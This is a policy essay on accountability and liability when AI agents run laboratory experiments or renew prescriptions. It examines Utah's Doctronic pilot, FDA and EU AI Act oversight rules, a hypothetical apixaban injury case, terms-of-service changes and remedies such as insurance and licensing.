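A laboratory head already answers for the work of students, technicians and software, so science arguably needs no new kind of accountability, provided that people can trace every action. If records show who gave an agent its task, what it did and who approved the result, institutions can apply existing rules to those people. Tomašev and colleagues want shared infrastructure to track accountability and liability in this way, because a single project may pass between people and agents at several institutions. Without it, each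 institution could plausibly blame the next.

Tracing identifies a responsible person but does not enable that person to check the work. An author who signs a new agent-written paper every day is accountable in name only, because the signature no longer shows that anyone checked the paper. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". Punishing the author after an error comes to light may deter others, but other scientists may already have built on the result.

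Science has long accepted papers that no single author could check in full. A physics paper, for example, can have thousands of authors. But in a well-run collaboration, someone understands each part and can answer questions about it, whereas a paper by one scientist and a team of agents may have parts that nobody has understood. The collective standard that Bodkin and colleagues propose would fit both cases. Authors would name a person who can explain and defend each important step, and leave out any result that lacks such a person. This would limit scientists working with agents to publishing only as many papers as people can understand, which is a real drawback if many of the omitted results are correct.

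### Hazardous steps in an automated laboratory

DiscoveryAgent works only with data, so its users could undo a mistake by returning to an earlier checkpoint. A laboratory cannot undo a mistake after a robot has mixed two chemicals that explode or used up the last of a sample. In physical experiments, someone has to approve at least the dangerous or irreversible steps before they happen.

Laboratories already have procedures for approving hazardous work. US workplace safety rules, for example, require employers whose laboratories use hazardous chemicals to specify which operations need prior approval. Many institutions also have committees that review work with dangerous microbes or altered genes. These procedures rely on a person proposing an experiment and then carrying out roughly what the reviewers approved. But an agent may change the plan many times in one night, as A-Lab did whenever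 a recipe failed.

Asking a person to approve every change would remove much of the benefit of automation, and the approver would probably stop reading the requests carefully. It would be better to approve limits in advance, such as a list of chemicals, maximum quantities and a temperature range. Ordinary software that the agent cannot alter would enforce these limits, and the agent would need a person's approval to go outside them. The agent should not judge whether its own steps are safe. Ding and colleagues note that when ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, was tested by its developers, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct from flawed outcomes when evaluating its own work. Newer models are better, but an independent limit still protects people when the model is wrong.

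Responsibility can be divided along the same lines. The scientist who sets the agent's goal should answer for the choice of experiment, and the laboratory that runs the robots should answer for the limits and the emergency stop. A company that supplies the robots or the agent should answer for defects in them. The division is harder when a scientist sends an agent's instructions to an automated laboratory elsewhere, because the scientist may not know the equipment and the laboratory may not know what the product is for. Emami and colleagues consider it unclear who is accountable when a research agent assists with harmful or sensitive work. Until that is settled, the scientist and the laboratory should agree before the first run on who reviews the hazards, who may change the limits and who may stop the robots.

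## What the law requires and who is liable when a medical agent errs

Unlike a scientist, who can agree with a laboratory beforehand on who is liable for a robot's mistake, a patient has little chance to negotiate with the company that renews her prescription, so she depends on the law. Regulators can require a human to check an agent's decision before it takes effect, and courts can make someone pay damages if the decision harms her. But legislators wrote most of these rules assuming that people prescribe drugs and companies sell products, and an agent that prescribes fits neither category well.

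### Where US law requires a human

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices and the states regulate doctors. Software can count as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, but in 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software. Two law firms' guides, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), explain the exemption, which has four conditions:

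1. The software does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to her.
4. She can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

For example, a program might warn a doctor that her patient takes both apixaban, a blood thinner, and naproxen, a painkiller that adds to the risk of bleeding. If it also shows her the guideline behind the warning, it probably qualifies for the exemption. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that exempt software does not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after it reaches the market. An agent that sends a prescription renewal straight to the pharmacy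 fails the last two conditions, because no professional receives a recommendation to review.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a doctor only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The revision did much less to ease the rules for patient software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's policies still cover patient software that meets the definition of a device, and the training provider CITI Program describes such tools as "generally device territory".

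These rules do not require a doctor to review the software's output. The exemption covers software that a doctor could check, whether or not she does. Devices do not always need a doctor either. In 2018 the FDA authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The FDA can, however, require evidence that a device is safe and works.

Doctronic's agent looks like a device under the FDA's conditions. The company's executives consider it part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, presumably because it classes UpDoc as insulin-dosing software rather than a chatbot. Perrone reports that the agency has indicated it will take a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration.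 Even if the federal device rules apply to the agent, they therefore give a patient in Utah little protection.

Prescribing law is stricter. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, and federal law lets a pharmacy dispense a prescription drug only on such a professional's order. Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce the state's rules against Doctronic, which the law firm Sheppard Mullin calls "a significant departure from traditional state medical practice controls" in *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. But Utah cannot waive federal law. To account for this, Doctronic's *Terms of Service* name a licensed doctor as the prescriber of every renewal, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". That may satisfy the wording of the federal rule, but a court could reasonably question whether the licensing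 requirement serves its purpose if the doctor makes no decision.

Texas has also waived some rules for AI, but it requires doctors who use AI in a diagnosis to review the output and tell the patient they used it, as Doctronic acknowledges in its terms. This requirement is closer to compulsory review than anything in the FDA's guidance, although it applies only when a doctor is already involved.

### What Europe's Article 14 requires, and when

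The European Union's AI Act has a whole article on human oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Most software that guides diagnosis or treatment is in this group. In plain words, its five paragraphs require the following:

1. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
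2. The aim of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could foresee.
3. Oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the user to put in place, or do both.
4. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse it, and stop the system safely.
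5. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications. This does not concern medicine.

Article 26 adds that a hospital or other user must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules do not require a human to approve each decision. The sampling planned for the third phase of Utah's pilot might be acceptable under Article 14 for melatonin but would be much harder to defend for apixaban, because oversight has to match the risk. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part of the rules, since bad advice misled even the trained doctors in the Lahore trial.

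Article 14 does not yet apply to any medical system. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the changes were in force by late July (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in medical devices, the rules now start on August 2, 2028, a year later than before (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). For emergency triage systems, which are on a separate list of high-risk uses, they start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The European Parliament sensibly wanted standards and support to be ready first. But a system already on the market when the rules start will generally have to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so the delay gives companies more time to launch products that don't have to comply with Article 14.

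In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. For now, European patients depend more on older laws than on the Act. Medical device rules already require evidence of safety, and EU drug law defines a prescription as something a qualified professional issues, so a company could not simply copy the Utah pilot in Europe before Article 14 applies.

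### Who could be sued over one blood thinner

Suppose a 70-year-old woman in Utah takes apixaban to prevent strokes, and another doctor has recently prescribed naproxen for her knee. Doctronic's pilot has reached its third phase, so no doctor checks her renewal beforehand. She tells the agent about the naproxen, but it renews the apixaban for 90 days. Five weeks later she bleeds from a stomach ulcer and spends a week in the hospital.

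The case is hypothetical, and nobody can be sure how a court would decide it. Health law professor Michelle Mello told Stanford Law School that courts have not settled whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

An injured patient could make two main kinds of claim. For malpractice, she would have to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful professional, and so caused her injury. She would usually need a medical expert to testify about the standard. For product liability, she would have to prove that a product had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous and that the defect caused the injury. She would not always have to prove that the company was careless.

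**The developer.** Her strongest claim is probably against Doctronic, because she told its agent about the painkiller and the agent ignored it. She could argue that a careful company would have sent her case to a doctor, as the state itself proposed in May for any patient on apixaban who has recently started such a painkiller. The company might answer that many human clinicians would also have approved the renewal. The Utah Office of AI Policy supported that defense by writing that covering clinicians often approve refills with little individual review. But a common practice can still be careless, and few experts would defend ignoring a drug that the patient had just mentioned.

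In a product liability claim, the woman would first have to show that the agent is a product. US courts have often treated software as a service or as information, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against the maker of the chatbot Character.AI to the extent that it concerned the app's design. She would then have to show that the agent was defective. When a claim alleges a faulty design, many courts ask whether a safer alternative was available. An obvious alternative here is a fixed rule that blocks any apixaban renewal for a patient who takes naproxen. Makers of drugs and devices often argue that they only have to warn the doctor, who then warns the patient, but that argument is weak if no doctor saw the renewal.

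Her case would be harder to win if the problem were failing kidneys that nobody had tested. The agent would have made no obvious mistake with the information it had, and she would have to prove that the company should have required a recent blood test.

The doctor named on the renewal never saw it. Under Doctronic's current terms, the woman is still his patient, and each renewal "constitutes the practice of medicine by that physician", so it would be hard for him to deny that he owed her a duty of care. She would still have to prove that the agent's mistake counts as his, or that no careful doctor would have let his name be used by a system that allowed this combination of drugs. In phase one, when a doctor approves each renewal, the simpler question would be whether he should have noticed the naproxen.

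In the state's agreement with Doctronic, the Utah Office of AI Policy and the licensing division promise not to enforce certain conduct rules against a doctor whose role is "solely" to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. Read literally, this does not protect a doctor who reviews the renewal. A doctor who reviewed it and missed the naproxen could face licensing discipline, while one who never looked would be protected. The agreement preserves the woman's right to sue either doctor.

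Doctronic's doctors work through affiliated medical practices. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's malpractice, so the practice may be liable if the doctor is. If the doctor is an independent contractor, the patient would need to show that the practice controlled his work or led her to believe he worked for it. She could also try to prove that the practice itself was careless in adopting or supervising the agent.

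Her own clinic is a less likely defendant. Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber to a renewal and leaves patients to do so, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). It is hard to blame doctors for failing to correct a decision they did not know about. But a doctor who prescribed the naproxen knowing that the woman took apixaban may well share the blame.

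A pharmacist who correctly fills a valid prescription is usually not liable for the prescriber's bad judgment. The woman would have to prove that the pharmacist knew or should have known of a specific danger. If the pharmacy had also dispensed the naproxen, its computer should have warned of the interaction, and she would have a reasonable case. If she had bought the naproxen over the counter, the pharmacy might have had no record of it. The notice that a renewal came from an AI is a useful safeguard, but a lawyer could use it to argue that the pharmacist should have looked more closely.

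Utah approved the pilot, but state law largely protects the government from claims over its decisions to grant permits and similar approvals. A claimant would need to find some other careless act by an official that the immunity doesn't cover, which would be difficult. Doctronic has also agreed to cover claims against the state's AI office and licensing division that arise from Doctronic's work in the pilot.

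She must also prove causation against every defendant. A doctor might have kept her on apixaban, which prevents strokes, and stopped the naproxen, and she would argue that she probably would not have bled in that case. If the company carelessly skipped a review, it could use the evidence that reviewers often miss errors to argue that the reviewer would probably have approved the renewal anyway.

In Utah, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose the patient's losses are $200,000 and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the doctor, 10% to the pharmacy and 10% to her, for not reading a warning on the naproxen. She could collect at most $120,000 from the developer, $40,000 from the doctor and $20,000 from the pharmacy. If she failed to sue the doctor in time, the developer would not have to make up his $40,000. This division is fair to each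 defendant, but a patient with claims against several has to identify, sue and collect from each one.

### What Doctronic's terms allow

When the pilot began, the woman would have had a further problem. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* noted in March 2026 that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The state's AI office objected in May that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims, and proposed several changes. Doctronic has since made most of them:

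| | Earlier terms | State's proposal, May 2026 | Current terms for Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Remove the clause and do not replace it | Clause removed |
| Doctor–patient relationship | Denied | Remove the denial for renewals | Patient has a relationship with the named doctor |
| Most the company will pay | $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | Do not apply this cap to renewals | The limits of the relevant insurance |
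| Disputes | Individual arbitration | No change proposed | Individual arbitration |

An earlier rewrite of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* already contained the changes by late June, so some later accounts are out of date. In November, for example, Nonalgorithmic still described terms that denied a doctor–patient relationship.

The old cap would have been far too low for someone who spent a week in the hospital. At $4 a renewal, six months of fees would rarely exceed $200. A court might have refused to enforce the cap, as California's Supreme Court did with a hospital's waiver in 1963, but a patient who read the clause might never have called a lawyer.

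A cap also weakens a company's reason to prevent harm. Suppose that one apixaban renewal in 10,000 causes an injury worth $200,000. The expected harm per renewal is

$200,000 / 10,000 = $20.

With a $200 cap, the company's expected cost would be only two cents per renewal. If a doctor's check cost $5 and prevented half of these injuries, it would prevent an average of $10 of harm per renewal. A company that paid for all the harm would have good reason to buy the check, but a company with the cap would save only one cent by doing so.

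The new limit is much better, though not quite what the state asked for. Doctronic's terms do not give the amount of its insurance, so a patient cannot know what the limit is. The limit could also matter a great deal if one faulty update harmed many people. If thirty patients lost $200,000 each and the policy paid at most $3 million in total, they would receive half of their $6 million in losses. The terms also still exclude indirect and punitive damages where the law allows.

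The arbitration clause in Doctronic's terms remains the main obstacle for an injured patient. She gives up a jury trial and cannot join a class action, which matters most when the same error causes many people small losses. She can opt out only by writing to Doctronic within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms, long before most patients would know they had a claim. The clause covers disputes with Doctronic itself, so she might have to arbitrate against the company while suing the pharmacy in court, and each could blame the other. The state should have asked Doctronic to drop the clause for injuries from renewals.

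She would also need the agent's records. The state excused the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, although Doctronic promised in its proposal to log every decision. A court or arbitrator could order the company to produce the log, but she would have to start a case before knowing what the log contained.

### The same injury in Europe

A new EU Product Liability Directive would make several parts of an injured patient's case easier. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI. The patient can claim from the developer without proving that it was careless, but she must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm.

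The directive also helps claimants who can't see inside the system to prove that it was defective. If a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

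If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for an injured patient, but she shows that a defect or its role in her injury is likely, the court must presume whichever she has shown to be likely, unless the developer disproves it. This would help the woman with failing kidneys more than the woman who took naproxen, whose evidence is already strong.

A developer cannot use its terms of service to limit this liability, so neither Doctronic's old cap nor its new one would limit such a claim. The developer also generally remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce. It can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict this defense.

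The directive does not cover a doctor's bad judgment, which still falls under each country's malpractice law. The Commission proposed another directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient may therefore find it easier to win against the developer than against the clinic that chose the agent, even if the clinic was more to blame. Because Article 14 has been delayed, the patient also cannot use a breach of its rules to establish a defect until they apply.

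### The reviewer who takes the blame

Putting a doctor's name on each renewal gives patients someone to sue, but the doctor may have had little power to prevent the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

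One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of the plane. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they had to take over within seconds. Elish argues that investigators who stop at the pilots' mistakes will miss the design that made those mistakes more likely.

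A doctor who reviews renewals for Doctronic could end up in a similar position. He did not choose the model, write its questions or decide which records it can see. If he approves hundreds of good renewals and then misses one drug interaction, the log will show his name beside the error. The company could call the miss human error and leave the agent unchanged.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. Green argues that a government can then adopt a flawed algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the human in charge. The oversight rule makes the algorithm look safer than it is and shifts responsibility away from the officials who chose it.

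Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies well to the FDA's exemption. A company does not have to prove to the FDA that its software works if a doctor can check the recommendations. Utah used the same reasoning when it refused to suspend the pilot on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and that the planned oversight works, before using either. The public could then examine the evidence.

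Defenders of human review point, with good reason, to the short line of responsibility that Jaiswal and colleagues describe, in which the patient can hold a named doctor to account. Without that doctor, the patient may have to sue a company whose software she cannot inspect. The doctor can also apologize, explain what happened and treat her. Some reviewers catch errors, such as the omission of abdominal pain from g-AMIE's note, so removing reviewers because they are imperfect would leave some patients worse off.

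Doctors can refuse to sign renewals without recent test results, and the risk of a lawsuit gives them a reason to do so. Elish's argument is strongest when a reviewer cannot refuse, for example because the company sets a quota or hides the records the reviewer needs, and weaker for a senior doctor who helped design the system and is paid to take responsibility for it.

The best answer to Elish is to match a doctor's liability to his control. A doctor whose name is on a renewal should have time to review it, the records he needs and the power to stop the system. If he has none of these, the company should bear the loss. Green's argument is harder to answer, because giving doctors more power does not make them better at noticing errors. Only a test with known errors can show whether they catch enough of them, and none of the US or EU rules described here requires one.

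### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposal is to hold the developer liable when its agent makes an error while acting without review. The American Medical Association has argued that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage this risk and should accept liability. The company behind the eye-screening system that the FDA authorized in 2018 agreed to do so. The argument is strong because the developer can correct an error for every patient at once.

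However, strict liability could discourage some good systems. Doctors pay compensation only for careless mistakes, so if developers had to pay for every harmful mistake, an agent that harmed half as many people as doctors do could still cost more in compensation. One solution would be to hold an autonomous agent to the standard of the careful clinician it replaces, and to presume that the developer is at fault unless its records show otherwise. This would burden developers less than strict liability and spare patients much of the difficulty of proving fault.

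**Compulsory insurance.** A patient who wins a claim against a startup with no money may collect little. Doctronic told Stanford Law School that it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, but the state's agreement requires only adequate "financial resources" and sets no minimum amount of cover. Some states already require doctors to carry malpractice insurance, and they could extend the rule to agents. Insurers might also charge more to cover riskier drugs, such as apixaban, than to cover melatonin, whereas the state's phases of review are the same for both. At first, though, insurers will have few claims to base prices on, and they may exclude rare failures that affect thousands of patients at once.

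**Licensing.** Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who does not oppose AI prescribing, wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. He told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which tested diagnosis, a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner. Its first diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time.

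Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute says doctors' economic fears explain much of the opposition. Doctors have an interest in keeping the work, but that does not answer Bressman's point about missing evidence. Licensing could supply that evidence if each license covered one task and one version of the agent. A general license would be much riskier, because an agent that passed a test on prescription renewals could then start patients on new drugs, and an update could change its behavior the day after the test.

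Federal approval can also limit patients' right to sue. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that people injured by devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review generally cannot sue under state law for a faulty design. Legislators who create a license for AI should therefore state that it does not protect the developer from claims.

**Incident reporting.** Licensing tests an agent before it reaches patients, and incident reports can reveal errors those tests missed. US device makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA, and European makers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. If the FDA does not treat Doctronic's agent as a device, the company has to report only to Utah, which requires it to disclose complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of.

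The company may never learn of them. A hospital that treated the woman's ulcer would see apixaban and naproxen on her medication list and might assume a doctor had renewed both. Her own doctor would not have received an alert. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Doctronic already sends its refills to Surescripts, the network that many record systems use for medication histories. Marking each refill there as an AI renewal would let the hospital see where the prescription came from and report the injury to the state and the company.
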